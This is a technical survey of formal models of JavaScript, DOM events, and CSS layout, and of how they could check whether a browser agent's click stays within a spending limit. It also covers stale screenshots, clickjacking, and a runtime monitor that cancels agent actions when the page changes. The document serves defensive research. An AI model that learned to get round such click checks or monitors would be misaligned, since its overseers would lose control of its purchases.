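JavaScript has an unusually precise standard, ECMA-262, which the committee TC39 maintains. It gives most of the language's behaviour as numbered steps in restricted English, almost like program code. The language often behaves in surprising ways. *JavaScript Language Design and Implementation in Tandem*, by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, includes a function that compares its input with the negation of that input. It returns true for an empty array, even though it looks as if it must always return false, because JavaScript converts both sides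 to the number 0.

JSCert, which a British and French team presented in 2014, is a Coq model of edition 5.1 of the JavaScript standard (ES5.1). Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2015) describe in *A Trusted Mechanised Specification of JavaScript* how the team tried to make it trustworthy. Most lines of the standard correspond to one or two formal rules, so a JavaScript expert and a Coq expert can compare the standard and the model side by side. The team also wrote an interpreter, JSRef, and proved for the core chapters of the standard that whenever JSRef returns a result, JSCert allows that result. By 2015, JSRef passed 2,437 of 2,782 tests of those chapters. Most of the failures came from features the team had left out, such as for-in loops and the syntax for writing arrays.

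Park, Ștefănescu and Roșu (2015) covered more in *KJS*. Their model passed all 2,782 core tests. Of the browser engines they compared, only Chrome's did the same. They also found rules in the standard that no official test exercised, wrote tests for them and discovered bugs in the engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox.

KJS also exposed a gap in the JavaScript standard, which does not specify what a for-in loop should do in certain cases where a script deletes a property during the loop. When Park and colleagues ran an example, Chrome and Safari visited two properties and Firefox visited one. A model that allows only Chrome's behaviour is unsound for Firefox, so modellers must either include both outcomes or build a model for each browser. KJS reports an error when a program reaches such a case, which at least warns the user that the outcome depends on the browser.

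Parts of JavaScript that the early models covered in little detail have since been modelled more fully. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (2024) covers the patterns that scripts use to search text, for example to check the format of a postcode. A working engine derived from the model gave the same results as Irregexp, the engine in Chrome, on every one of thousands of random tests.

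### Extracting the model from the standard

Hand-written models soon fell behind the language. The first edition of the JavaScript standard, in 1997, had 95 pages, and ES5.1 had 258. Since 2015, TC39 has issued a new edition every year, and a recent one has 827 pages. In 2019, the KAIST group's own analysis tools were still based on ES5, the 2009 edition.

That year Jihyeok Park, a doctoral student in the group, suggested using a program to translate the standard into an interpreter. The standard's sentences follow common patterns, so software can turn a step such as "Let array be ! ArrayCreate(0)" directly into an instruction. The resulting tool, ESMeta, produces a complete interpreter from the text of a given edition. The group first tried this on the 2019 edition, and the interpreter passed 16,355 of 18,064 applicable tests. All 1,709 failures came from nine mistakes in the standard, four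 of them previously unknown.

TC39 has used ESMeta since November 2022 to check every proposed change to the standard and to run new tests. ESMeta can catch the kind of mistake that once appeared in the definition of Math.round, which rounds a number. The text converted the input to a number n, but later steps used the unconverted input. According to the current ESMeta repository, all 31,537 applicable tests run without error. The full suite, TC39's *Test262*, had more than 50,000 files in May 2025, and TC39 does not consider it complete.

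In *P4-SpecTec*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal model stays current only if the language's designers adopt it into their own process. They contrast JavaScript with P4, a language for network equipment. Researchers had formalized P4 several times, but separately from its official specification, and those models stayed close to a 2021 version.

### Why an exact language model does not predict a page

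Someone can use ESMeta's interpreter to work out what a piece of JavaScript does, step by step, but they need the whole script, its starting state and the result of every call the script makes to something outside the language.

Calls of this last kind are common because JavaScript has no built-in way to read a page or contact a server. The browser supplies functions for these tasks, which ECMA-262 does not define. Suppose the order button's handler uses one of them, fetch, to ask the server for the final total and then submits an order for that amount. The formal model of JavaScript determines that the two amounts are equal, but not whether they are $47 or $53, so a sound check must allow for both and block the click.

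Knowing the script is still an improvement over WebSpec, in which a page could place an order after any action. An exact model of the handlers could show that the "Cancel" button never leads to an order, so the check would let the agent click it.

Trying the click first in a copy of the page would not solve the problem, because when the handler calls fetch, the copy must either contact the real server, which may place the order, or use a guessed reply.

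The script may also be incomplete. A page can load more code from other companies while it runs, and JavaScript has functions, such as eval, that turn text into running code. If that text comes from a server, nobody can analyse it before it arrives. Verification tools often restrict these features. *JS-2-GIL and Test262*, part of the documentation for a tool called Gillian, reports that the tool passes all 8,797 applicable tests from a 2016 version of the official suite. However, the tool does not support one form of eval, and it applies stricter rules than the standard to functions created from text.

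Even complete code can be hard to understand. Developers usually merge a site's scripts into one file and minify it, which shortens the names. An interpreter runs the result just as well, but a person who has to state what each function should do may first have to work out that a variable called t holds the order total.

Even in principle, no algorithm can tell for every click handler whether it will place an order. Suppose a handler runs some program Q and then places a $53 order. The click leads to an order exactly when Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish. This limit is less serious in practice because a checker can refuse any click whose outcome it cannot determine, and few shops run difficult computations when a customer clicks the order button.

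Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, already work in this cautious way, by overestimating what a program may do. Mistakes about JavaScript's odd cases can make them unsound, and the KAIST researchers report that hand-built analysers have contained many of them. They therefore derived an analyser from the standard's text, as they had the interpreter, and found that it outperformed the best hand-built ones. ESMeta's developers have since temporarily removed the derived analyser while they improve it.

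An analyser for web pages also needs a model of the DOM. Raad and colleagues note that TAJS, a well-known analyser, treats DOM trees as black boxes, while a later framework can describe their structure precisely. An analyser that cannot distinguish the field for the total from the field for a discount code has to assume that a change to either may change the order.

### WebAssembly, a language designed with a formal semantics

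WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Developers often write programs in other languages and compile them to it. Its designers made a formal semantics part of the standard from the start (Rossberg, 2025, *SpecTec has been adopted*). They must also specify every new feature formally before they can standardize it, according to the abstract of a 2025 keynote at ECOOP, a conference on programming languages.

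In March 2025 the group responsible for WebAssembly voted to write future editions of the specification with a tool called SpecTec. Contributors write each rule once, in a form that software can read. One rule, for example, replaces an "if" instruction with its first branch when the condition is not zero. SpecTec generates the mathematical definitions and the prose explanation from these rules, and it can also produce an interpreter. According to WebAssembly's announcement (2025), version 3.0, from September 2025, is the first edition made this way.

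A formal semantics did not prevent every mistake. The researcher Conrad Watt found errors in version 1.0 of the standard while writing machine-checked proofs about it. But people could find and settle such errors by proof because the standard was already defined mathematically.

Moving a shop's checkout code to WebAssembly would make the code easier to verify, but it would not make the outcome of an order predictable. WebAssembly code has to call JavaScript functions to read the page or contact a server, and WebAssembly's semantics does not determine what those functions return.

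### What cheaper proofs would change

There is good evidence that browsers lack complete formal models partly because building them takes so much work. Gardner and colleagues said that covering all of JavaScript's standard libraries by hand would be "a mammoth task", and JavaScript is only one of the standards involved. The DOM and shadow DOM groups together made up about 1.3 percent of the official web test files that Herzberg counted. The number of tests is a rough measure of a standard's size, but it suggests how much of the web platform lies outside the Core DOM.

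The DOM standard and the HTML standard, which defines forms and buttons, are both "living standards", which their maintainers update continuously instead of issuing editions. A formal model of the DOM has to follow a fixed snapshot of its standard, so it also needs upkeep as the standard changes.

AI systems that can write models and proofs with little human effort could take over much of this work. The DOM standard would be a promising place to start, because parts of it are written as step-by-step algorithms, like ECMA-262. For example, it gives six numbered steps for inserting a node, and Brucker and Herzberg's definition follows them almost line by line. Other parts require judgement. The standard does not explain how to find a node's parent, so Brucker and Herzberg chose to search the whole heap for a node that lists the given node as a child.

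Proofs that are easy to produce could also help with individual shops' websites. The browser has to download a handler's code before running it, so a checker can read the code too. If a shop changed its script, an AI system could write a proof about the new version, and a small trusted program could check that proof quickly. This would address much of the upkeep problem for code that runs in the browser.

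Making sure that the models are right would be harder. JSCert's developers misread the standard's rules for deleting a variable in JavaScript's strict mode, and they made the same mistake in both the model and the interpreter. The proof that the two agreed was still valid, and the developers have found no errors in it. An AI system that misread a standard could likewise produce valid proofs about an incorrect model. Official tests help catch such mistakes, but only where tests exist, and browsers sometimes depart from the standard.

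JavaScript is a useful test of how much it would help to reduce the labour of formal modelling, because ESMeta has already removed most of the work of keeping the JavaScript model current. The model still cannot predict what a server will reply, and a proof cannot supply that information. With good models of HTML and events too, an AI system might prove that the order button sends exactly one order, for the amount in a particular form field. Whether the agent keeps to the $50 limit would then depend on whether the shop charges that amount.

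## How a click becomes running code

Once the browser finds which element was clicked, it creates an event and runs the handlers that the page has registered for it. These may include handlers on the "Place order" button and on the elements that contain it, and any of them can stop the rest from running. The DOM standard describes this procedure, called event dispatch, precisely enough that researchers have built formal models of it. A checker can use these models to work out which functions a click runs and what they do, but they are of very little use without the page's code.

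### Capture, target and bubble

Suppose the order button sits inside a form, and the form inside the body of the page. The browser first lists the button and all its ancestors up to the root of the document. This list is the propagation path, and the browser goes along it in three phases:

1. In the capture phase, it starts at the root and moves down to the form, running any handlers that the page registered specifically for this phase.
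2. In the target phase, it runs the button's own handlers.
3. In the bubble phase, it moves from the form back up to the root and runs the other handlers on those elements. Some kinds of event skip this phase.

Finally, the browser carries out the default action, its own built-in response to the event, such as following a link or submitting a form.

If a handler calls stopPropagation, the browser runs the remaining handlers on the current element but visits no further elements. If it calls stopImmediatePropagation, the browser skips those remaining handlers too. In both cases, the default action still happens unless a handler calls preventDefault, which doesn't stop other handlers from running.

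Handlers can also change the page during dispatch. The propagation path stays fixed, so if a capture handler on the form deletes the order button, the button's handlers still run. But the browser looks up each element's handlers only when the event reaches that element, so a capture handler on the body can first add or remove handlers on the button.

Developers often register one handler on a shared ancestor instead of one on each button, because the shared handler keeps working when the page's structure changes. The handler uses the event's target to look up which button the user clicked. On a page built this way, "Place order" and "Cancel" run the same function, so a checker has to follow what the function does with the target.

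### The first formal model of dispatch

*Modeling and Reasoning about DOM Events* (Lerner, Carroll and colleagues, 2012) presented the first formal model of this procedure. The model is 1,200 lines of commented code in Redex, a language for writing semantics that a computer can run. It treats dispatch as a machine with five states: building the path, collecting an element's handlers, choosing the next handler, running it, and carrying out the default action. The researchers linked each paragraph of the standard to the matching part of the model so that readers could compare them.

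They proved that the path never changes once the browser has built it, and that dispatch is deterministic, so each step of the dispatch has only one successor in T, as with the Core DOM's operations. They also proved that dispatch always finishes if every handler finishes and none starts another dispatch.

Lerner and colleagues used the model to generate small test pages and found that real browsers sometimes differed from its predictions and from one another. In one test, an element around the clicked one has two handlers for the same phase, and the first removes the second. According to the model, the second still runs, because the browser has already copied the list of handlers. Internet Explorer and Opera did run it, but Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not. In some tests of older-style handlers, which a page sets through attributes such as onclick, Internet Explorer, Chrome and Firefox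 all differed from one another and from the model.

The researchers also used the model to explain a bug in the email program Thunderbird. The Nostalgy extension let users save a message by pressing S, and the Conversations extension added a box for quick replies. When a user typed an "s" in the box, the focus jumped to Nostalgy's save menu. Conversations had called stopPropagation on the "keydown" event, but the default action of "keydown" is to create a second event, "keypress", which Nostalgy was listening for. Calling preventDefault fixed the problem in the model but not in Thunderbird, which created the second event anyway, contrary to the standard.

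Extensions can add handlers to a shop's page in the same way, so a model of the "Place order" button that is based only on the shop's code could miss a handler that runs on the user's machine.

Some sites put third-party widgets in a sandbox that stops them from calling the host page's code, but a widget could still manipulate the page through events. Lerner and colleagues describe a hypothetical widget that looks like a typing game, in which the user's keystrokes bubble up to handlers on the host page. By stopping some letters and letting others through, the widget could forge input that the user never meant to give the page.

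The model has no frames and uses a few simple commands in place of JavaScript, so it cannot compute what an order handler does. It also leaves the default actions to a future model of HTML. The draft standard this model was based on soon changed. In January 2013, Lerner reported two problems with the draft to a web standards mailing list, and Maynard, another participant, recommended using its successor, DOM4.

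### JaVerT.Click and its queue

Sampaio, Fragoso Santos and colleagues (2020), in *A Trusted Infrastructure for Symbolic Analysis of Event-Driven Web Applications*, combined event dispatch with a full semantics of a version of JavaScript. Their tool, JaVerT.Click, also covers promises, objects that stand for a result that has yet to arrive, such as a server's reply. A script can attach a function to a promise that runs once the result arrives.

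The tool is based on what the researchers call the Core Event Semantics. It describes a running page as a configuration ⟨c, h, q⟩:

- c is the state of the program: its variables, its objects in memory (including the page tree) and the point that execution has reached.
- h is the handler register, which gives a list of functions for each type of event.
- q is a queue of waiting work. Most entries are pairs (f, v), meaning "run function f with argument v". Others hold a paused computation and the condition for resuming it.

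JavaScript's semantics determines how c changes. When the program does something involving events, it produces one of six labels, and the event semantics updates h or q accordingly.

| Label | What the program is doing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| addHdlr⟨e, f⟩ | Registering function f for event e | Adds f to the list for e in h |
| remHdlr⟨e, f⟩ | Removing that registration | Deletes f from the list |
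| sDispatch⟨e, v⟩ | Triggering e for immediate handling | Puts the handlers at the front of q, followed by the rest of the current computation |
| aDispatch⟨e, v⟩ | Triggering e for later handling | Puts the handlers at the back of q |
| schedule⟨f, v⟩ | Scheduling f, for example when a promise settles | Puts (f, v) at the back of q |
| await⟨v, p⟩ | Pausing a function until condition p holds | Puts the rest of the function at the back of q and returns v to its caller |

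A user's click has no label in this table because it comes from outside the program. It has a rule of its own, called Environment Dispatch:

*If h lists the functions f₁, …, fₙ for event e, then an outside event e with details v turns ⟨c, h, q⟩ into ⟨c, h, q ++ [(f₁, [e, v]), …, (fₙ, [e, v])]⟩.*

The symbol ++ joins two lists. Since c stays the same, the click does not interrupt the current computation. When it ends, another rule takes the first entry from the queue and starts it. If that entry is a paused computation whose condition does not hold yet, it goes to the back of the queue.

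The three phases of dispatch do not appear in this rule. For DOM events, the only function that Sampaio and colleagues register in h is their own JavaScript version of the dispatch procedure. The page's handlers stay attached to their elements, and this function finds them and runs them in order.

The dispatch function follows the DOM standard line by line, including a line that skips any handler the page has removed before its turn to run. This rule settles the disagreement that Lerner's group found, because it matches the behaviour of Chrome, Safari and Firefox and contradicts the 2012 model.

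Sampaio and colleagues' new implementation passed all 56 applicable tests in the official 83-test suite for DOM events. Twelve of those 56 tests failed in at least one of Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari, so the implementation follows the standard more closely than some browsers do. The standard makes an event's "bubbles" property read-only, but Sampaio and colleagues found that in all four browsers a handler could redefine it, making the browser run extra code during dispatch. Their implementation forbids this, so a checker's proof based on it might not cover code that a real browser would run.

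### The order button, with an update waiting

The $50 rule shows why the queue matters. For simplicity, this example omits the dispatch function and assumes that h lists only sendOrder for a click on the order button. The shop's script stores the price, 47, in the variable total. A reply from the server has just arrived with a $6 shipping cost, and addShipping, the function that will add it, is waiting in the queue. The agent's latest screenshot shows $47, and the agent clicks the order button.

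1. Before the click, q is [(addShipping, 6)].
2. The click appends the handler, so q becomes [(addShipping, 6), (sendOrder, [click, button])].
3. addShipping runs and sets total to 53.
4. sendOrder runs, reads total and sends an order for $53.

Now suppose the click comes just before the server's reply. The queue is then [(sendOrder, [click, button]), (addShipping, 6)]. The script sends an order for $47, which is already out of date, and adds the $6 shipping afterwards. The server determines whether the customer pays $47, pays $53 or gets an error message.

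A checker that had the code of both functions and the contents of the queue could compute the result in each case. It would refuse the click in the first case and could prove in the second that the request will contain $47. A screenshot alone would not be enough to distinguish the cases, because the page looks the same in both. The checker would also have to keep new events out of the queue between the check and the click, or account for them in the proof.

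### What a single queue leaves out

Under the HTML standard, a browser's event loop keeps waiting work in several task queues. *A dive into event loop specification* quotes an older wording of the loop's steps. In that version, the browser picks any task queue and runs the oldest task in it. It then performs a "microtask checkpoint", running all waiting microtasks, which are short follow-up jobs that include the functions scripts attach to promises. After that it may update the screen, and the loop starts again.

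Because the browser may pick any queue, it can handle a click before a server reply that arrived earlier. WHATWG, which maintains the HTML and DOM standards, describes in a 2014 revision of its text, *Lay the groundwork for interruptible microtasks*, how a browser can use this freedom to keep the interface responsive without starving the other queues. The browser must never process events from the same source out of order, so two clicks stay in sequence, but a click and a server reply might not. In the example, a sound model has to allow both $47 and $53, even if the checker can see everything that is waiting.

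Promises cause a more serious problem because the single queue can give the wrong answer. Suppose the reply's handler, onReply, settles a promise instead of adding the shipping itself, and the script has attached addShipping to that promise. The agent clicks while onReply is still waiting, so the queue is [onReply, sendOrder]. In the Core Event Semantics, onReply runs and puts addShipping at the back of the queue, behind sendOrder, so the predicted order is for $47. In a browser that follows the HTML standard, addShipping is a microtask and runs as soon as onReply has finished, before sendOrder, so the actual order is for $53. A checker that used the single queue would approve a click that breaks the rule.

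Browser engines have not always followed the standard on this point either. In *Perform microtask checkpoint after each task as spec'ed*, Niwa (2019) asked for the required checkpoint in WebKit, Safari's engine, and WebKit's developers have since added it. According to its documentation, Servo, another browser engine, performs checkpoints in several places, including after it runs a script, and its developers still have to clarify what counts as a task.

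The single queue also has no step for updating the screen. In a browser, total may already be 53 while the page still shows $47, because the script has run but the browser has not redrawn the page. A screenshot taken at that moment is out of date even if no work is waiting.

Existing theory can handle all of this. A second queue for microtasks would put the promise example in the right order, and a rule that allows several possible next states would cover the browser's choice among task queues. However, that rule would also make the checker refuse more clicks.

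### Bugs in real libraries

Sampaio and colleagues used JaVerT.Click to test two widely used libraries. The tool uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of some inputs, explores each branch the program could take, and records the conditions that lead there. One test can cover every event name of up to 20 characters. Every bug the tool reports occurs in some run of the program that the formal semantics allows, but a test that finds no bugs rules them out only up to the chosen bound.

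The first library, cash, helps scripts change pages and handle events. The researchers wrote eight symbolic tests, which ran in about four minutes and covered every line of its events module. They established, for example, that a handler runs only if a script has registered it, and that a handler registered for one use runs at most once. They also found two bugs:

- Registering a handler for an event named "valueOf" crashed the library. It looked up event names in a JavaScript object, and every such object inherits a function with that name.
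- A handler registered for "focus" did not run when a script triggered "focus", but did run when a script triggered "focusin". The library converted the first name to the second when registering a handler, but not when triggering an event.

The second library, p-map, applies a function to many items while limiting how many promises are pending at once. The tool found that p-map mishandled fractional limits, allowing two pending promises when the limit was 1.5. The library's developer fixed this by requiring the limit to be a whole number.

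Sampaio's doctoral thesis, *A Trusted Infrastructure for Symbolic Analysis of Event-based Web APIs* (2022), corrects two details of the earlier paper. The tests covered 98.76 percent of p-map's lines, not all of them. The developers of cash acknowledged the "valueOf" bug but decided not to fix it because they thought it would not occur in practice.

These are useful results about small programs. The cash library has 1,886 lines and p-map has 81. JaVerT.Click supports ES5 strict mode and translates some later JavaScript features into it. Its page model is DOM Core Level 1, the first version of the DOM. Of the 27 official event tests that the researchers excluded, 19 needed styling features such as scrolling and animation, and two needed requests to a server. A shop's checkout page normally depends on both styling features and server requests.

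The thesis extended the method to web workers, which are scripts that run in separate threads and exchange messages. The WHATWG HTML standard gives each thread its own event loop but does not fix the order in which threads run. Sampaio therefore made the scheduler, which picks the next thread, a replaceable part of the model. Tests of a third library, webworker-promise, established ten properties up to a bound and found three bugs. In one, the library failed if a worker sent back null. Sampaio also spent three months applying the tool at Amazon, where it found potential issues in two of three modules of a library used in the Prime Video app. The detailed results are confidential.

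Some of the tests for webworker-promise took more than ten minutes, so they would have to run before an agent needs the results. Someone would also have to write the tests and choose the events to try. Sampaio lists the automatic generation of event sequences as future work. Checking an agent's action is easier in one respect, because the proposed click is already known, but the check must still cover replies, timers and other events that may come before or after that click.

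### When the handler is unknown

In the earlier example, where addShipping is waiting in the queue, suppose sendOrder is replaced by a function g whose code the checker does not have. The same rule for a click gives [(addShipping, 6), (g, [click, button])]. The checker can still determine that g will run second and which event it will receive.

The next step is to run g, for which the semantics needs the function's body. Without it, a sound model has to treat any order as a possible result of running g, so the click fails the $50 check.

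The uncertainty also affects later clicks. While g runs, it can produce any of the six labels, so it might register a new handler on the "Cancel" button, remove an old one or schedule more work. Once g has finished, the checker can no longer determine what h and q contain, or which function the next click will run.

The browser has g's code, but many agents work from a screenshot or an accessibility tree, neither of which contains the page's handlers. A script inside the page cannot look them up directly either. The DOM standard gives every element a list of handlers, but Sampaio and colleagues point out that it does not declare the list as an attribute of the element's interface. Browser debugging tools can show the list, so a checker with the same access could find g and read its code. It could then replace the assumption that g may do anything with a description of what g does, up to the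 point where g calls a browser function or waits for a server that the model does not cover.

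## From a screen position to a page element

Before a browser can run a button's handlers, it must determine that the click landed on the button. An agent that works from screenshots supplies only a position, such as (600, 400), and the browser looks up which element lies there in the page's current layout. Researchers have encoded many of the layout rules for an automated solver and used them to prove facts about realistic page designs. The browser has already computed where everything is, which reduces an agent's need for such proofs. The greater difficulty is that the agent chooses its click from a screenshot that is several seconds old, and the page may change before the click lands.

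### How the browser finds the target

Web designers control a page's appearance with CSS, a language of rules that select elements and set properties such as their width, colour or position. Panchekha, Geller and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying That Web Pages Have Accessible Layout*, describe the many steps by which a browser turns these rules into a layout. Simplified, and with the handling of a click added, the process is as follows:

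1. The browser matches the rules to elements. If two rules conflict, the more specific one usually wins.
2. It creates rectangular boxes for the elements. A hidden element gets no box, while a paragraph also gets one for each line of text.
3. It computes widths, mostly from the width of the surrounding box, and then positions and heights, which depend on earlier boxes and on the contents.
4. Where boxes overlap, it works out the stacking order, meaning which box is in front.
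5. When a click arrives, it searches from front to back for the first box that contains the clicked point and accepts clicks. Browser developers call this search hit testing.

A transparent box can receive a click, and a page can let clicks pass through a visible box to whatever is behind it. The element a person sees at a point may therefore differ from the one hit testing finds there.

### Why the same position can mean a different element

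Suppose the order button is at (600, 400) in a wide window. If the user narrows the window, the shop's style sheet may move the order summary below the address form, so that a "Remove item" button is now at that position. Panchekha (2019), in *Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout*, lists less obvious influences on layout, including the user's preferred font size, whether the browser could download a font, and how it hyphenates words. Buttons are larger on Windows than on macOS, so the elements around them move too.

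Scrolling also changes the target. If the user has scrolled down by 300 pixels, the point (600, 400) in the window corresponds to (600, 700) in the page, except over elements that stay in place, such as some menu bars. Logging in can change the page itself, as the server may send a logged-in customer an order button where a guest would get a sign-in form.

An agent can get the units wrong even when the right page is in the right place. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a common failure in which agents confuse the pixels of a screenshot with the coordinates that the operating system uses for clicks. On a high-resolution display with two pixels per coordinate unit in each direction, an agent has to click at (600, 400) to hit a button at pixel (1200, 800) in the screenshot.

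### What each kind of observation omits

Screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree each omit something that affects what a click will do.

| Observation | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Everything visible, including drawings and the contents of nested frames | Elements that are covered, transparent or off-screen; often whether a control is enabled or has the keyboard focus |
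| DOM | Elements, text and attributes, including those off-screen or covered | The contents of canvas drawings; frames from other origins, if the agent reads the page through a script; positions and stacking order |
| Accessibility tree | Roles, names and states, such as "button", "Send" and "enabled", and often positions | Controls that the developer did not describe, such as image-only buttons; it may also be out of date |

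A canvas is a single element on which a script can draw anything, such as a map or a spreadsheet. Hit testing finds only the canvas, and the page's own script then determines which part of the drawing the user clicked. A model of layout therefore cannot identify the target without a model of that script. On a shopping site, the checkout page may show a payment company's form in a nested frame from another origin. The same-origin policy stops the shop's scripts from reading the form, but browser debugging tools can read it.

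*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source agents. Of these agents, 58 percent used only screenshots, 15 percent only structural information and 27 percent both. The researchers attributed 26.3 percent of the failures to observations that were missing, wrong, out of date or incomplete. In one case, a desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message and tried to click "Send", but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was not sent. The researchers started with 99 confirmed defects and then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents, so the 26.3 percent is a share of the defects found in the code, not a measure of how often users run into them.

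Liu and colleagues built a tool that combines observations, using accessibility information where it is available, then text recognized in the screenshot, then the image itself. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's agent Codex on a set of macOS tasks from 41.1 to 50.0 percent. The gain was larger in applications with useful accessibility information (45.2 to 55.3 percent) than in the others (27.8 to 33.3 percent). A richer observation would also let the formal check allow more clicks.

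### Layout as a problem for a solver

Panchekha's dissertation describes Cassius, a formal model of the core of CSS 2.1, the 2011 version of the standard. Cassius expresses layout as constraints in linear arithmetic, which consists of adding variables, comparing them and multiplying them by constants. For example, a constraint can set the top of one box equal to the bottom of the previous box plus the gap between them. The solver Z3, which WebSpec also uses, can search such constraints efficiently.

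The researchers first had to reformulate some rules. For example, the CSS standard defines the height of a line of text in terms of all the objects in the line, but solvers handle sets of arbitrary size poorly. The researchers instead go through the line object by object, tracking only the greatest height above the baseline, where the letters sit, and the greatest depth below it reached so far.

VizAssert, a tool built on Cassius, takes a page, a claim about its layout, and a range of window and font sizes. A simple claim is that the user can scroll to every link:

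*For every box b that belongs to a link, b.left ≥ 0 and b.top ≥ 0.*

Coordinates start at the top left corner of the page, and a user can scroll right or down but not past that corner. VizAssert uses Z3 to search a given range of sizes for a layout that breaks the claim. If there is none, the claim holds for every size in the range. The check took 5.1 minutes for a yoga studio's page with 36 elements and 239 style rules.

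Panchekha and colleagues took the 100 most recent designs from a site of free web page templates and kept the 62 that used only CSS features VizAssert supports. They checked 14 accessibility and design guidelines at window widths from 1,024 to 1,920 pixels, heights from 800 to 1,080 and default font sizes from 16 to 32. Of 502 checks, 414 succeeded, 64 found real errors, 13 gave false alarms and 11 timed out after 30 minutes. In one false alarm, VizAssert reported that the word "SALE" could overlap the text below it. The boxes did overlap, but only in the space reserved for the tails of letters such as "q", and "SALE" has no such letters.

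There is good evidence that the model is accurate for the features it covers. Panchekha compared Cassius with Firefox on 3,651 official tests, and the few differences came from known bugs in Firefox.

Larger pages take too long to verify as a whole. In *Modular verification of web page layout*, Panchekha, Ernst and colleagues (2019) split a page into components, such as a header and a footer, and verify each separately. On a blog about 11 times as large as the templates, this was between 11 and 1,027 times faster than checking the whole page. Someone has to choose the components and write the proof, which took 36 lines for the blog. But the proof of an unchanged component remains valid when another part of the page changes, which would reduce upkeep for a shop that often edits its product descriptions.

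### What a layout proof would add to a click check

An online shop could use VizAssert to prove that, at every supported window and font size, the only boxes overlapping the order button are those that contain it or are inside it. VizAssert's language for stating claims has no term for which box is in front, but the stacking order does not matter if no other box overlaps the button. An agent that clicked within the button's box would then hit the button.

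However, VizAssert does not handle JavaScript, tables, or the server code that generates pages. CSS 2.1 also lacks flexbox and grid, two layout systems that many current sites use. Panchekha and colleagues suggest combining VizAssert with an analysis that would compute every page tree a page's scripts can produce. For a busy checkout page, the number of trees could be very large.

At the moment of a click, a checker can call a browser function that quickly returns the element at a given point, so it does not need to solve the layout constraints. A proof is useful for layouts the browser has not yet produced. For example, it could show that a late font change cannot move "Delete account" under the pointer.

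### What the user saw and what the click did

A 2007 project comes closer to the comparison an agent check needs. In *A Systematic Approach to Uncover Security Flaws in GUI Logic*, Chen, Meseguer and colleagues modelled parts of Internet Explorer to find ways a website could mislead a careful user. When the user moved the mouse over a link, the browser showed its address in the status bar at the bottom of the window. The invariant was that clicking the link must open the address the user had just read there.

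The researchers studied the browser's source code and rewrote the relevant logic by hand in Maude, the tool the designers of the OP browser also used. The model's state includes the status bar's text and *memorizedURL*, the address the user remembers. In the model, the user moves the mouse over one element and then another, reads the status bar, and presses and releases the button. Maude searched page trees of up to six elements for cases where the remembered address differed from the one the browser opened.

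Chen and colleagues found nine flaws that let a browser display one address when the user hovered over an element and open another when the user clicked. In one, an image button sat inside a link, which was itself inside a form. Moving the mouse over the image displayed the link's address, but clicking it submitted the form to a different address. They also modelled how the browser loads pages and found four ways to show one site's address above another site's content, including a race between two page loads. Microsoft confirmed all 13 flaws and had fixed 11 when the paper appeared.

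For an agent, the last screenshot would take the place of *memorizedURL*, and the invariant would be that the control the agent saw is the one that acts. The model also shows why hit testing alone is not enough, since in Internet Explorer a click on a picture inside a button counted as a click on the button.

The method would be hard to repeat for every browser because Chen and colleagues had access to Microsoft's code. They claim completeness only for the code, flaws and page sizes they considered. They also generated the same small pages and tested them in the real browser, and found all nine status-bar flaws without the Maude model. The precise invariant and the systematic list of cases therefore seem to have mattered more than whether they used formal search or testing. The status-bar pages contained no scripts, so nothing on them could change between the time the user looked and the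 time the user clicked.

### When the page changes before the click lands

People already face a version of this problem called clickjacking, in which an attacker covers or disguises a control so that a user who means to click one thing clicks another. Sites can now forbid other sites from displaying their pages in frames, which blocks a common form of the attack. Browsers also briefly disable the buttons on some security prompts, so that a user who was about to click something else has time to notice the prompt.

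Such a delay gives an agent much less protection. Xu (2026) points out in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* that people watch the screen continuously, whereas an agent acts on a single screenshot. On ten desktop tasks, the time between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. An agent could therefore still click a prompt that became active after one second, even if it had planned the click before the prompt appeared.

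Security researchers call this kind of problem TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for browser agents. Let s_c be the page's state when the agent observes it, s_u the state when the action lands, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is exposed when:

*s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).*

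Even without an attacker, an advertisement that loads late on the Forbes home page can cover the place where an agent was about to click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) defines a "stale" action as one that was valid on the observed screen but that the screen's own changes have made invalid. Ordinary evaluations can miss such failures because, according to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), they typically treat the interface as if it does not change until the agent acts.

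Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DYNWEB, from nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added tests on five real sites. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| What changes after the agent looks | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | A subscription box covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
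| The validity of a step | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with interface changes act on elements instead of positions. If the layout shifts, their click still goes to the intended element, and if the element is gone, the action usually fails harmlessly. Another agent, Midscene, can read the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed in every case. Acting on elements did not help when the price changed, because the "Buy" button was still the right element. These results show that the agents had no reliable protection against such changes, but they don't measure how often the changes cause harm on ordinary sites.

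### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues address this by monitoring the page while the agent reasons. Two built-in browser functions record changes, one to the page tree and the other to the size of visible elements. If either has recorded a change by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this monitor to one of the agents that had failed all 14 cases and ran each case ten times, and no run failed. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change had made no difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click, compared with around 10 seconds of planning. A formal check would then have to consider only how the page might change in those 0.13 seconds.

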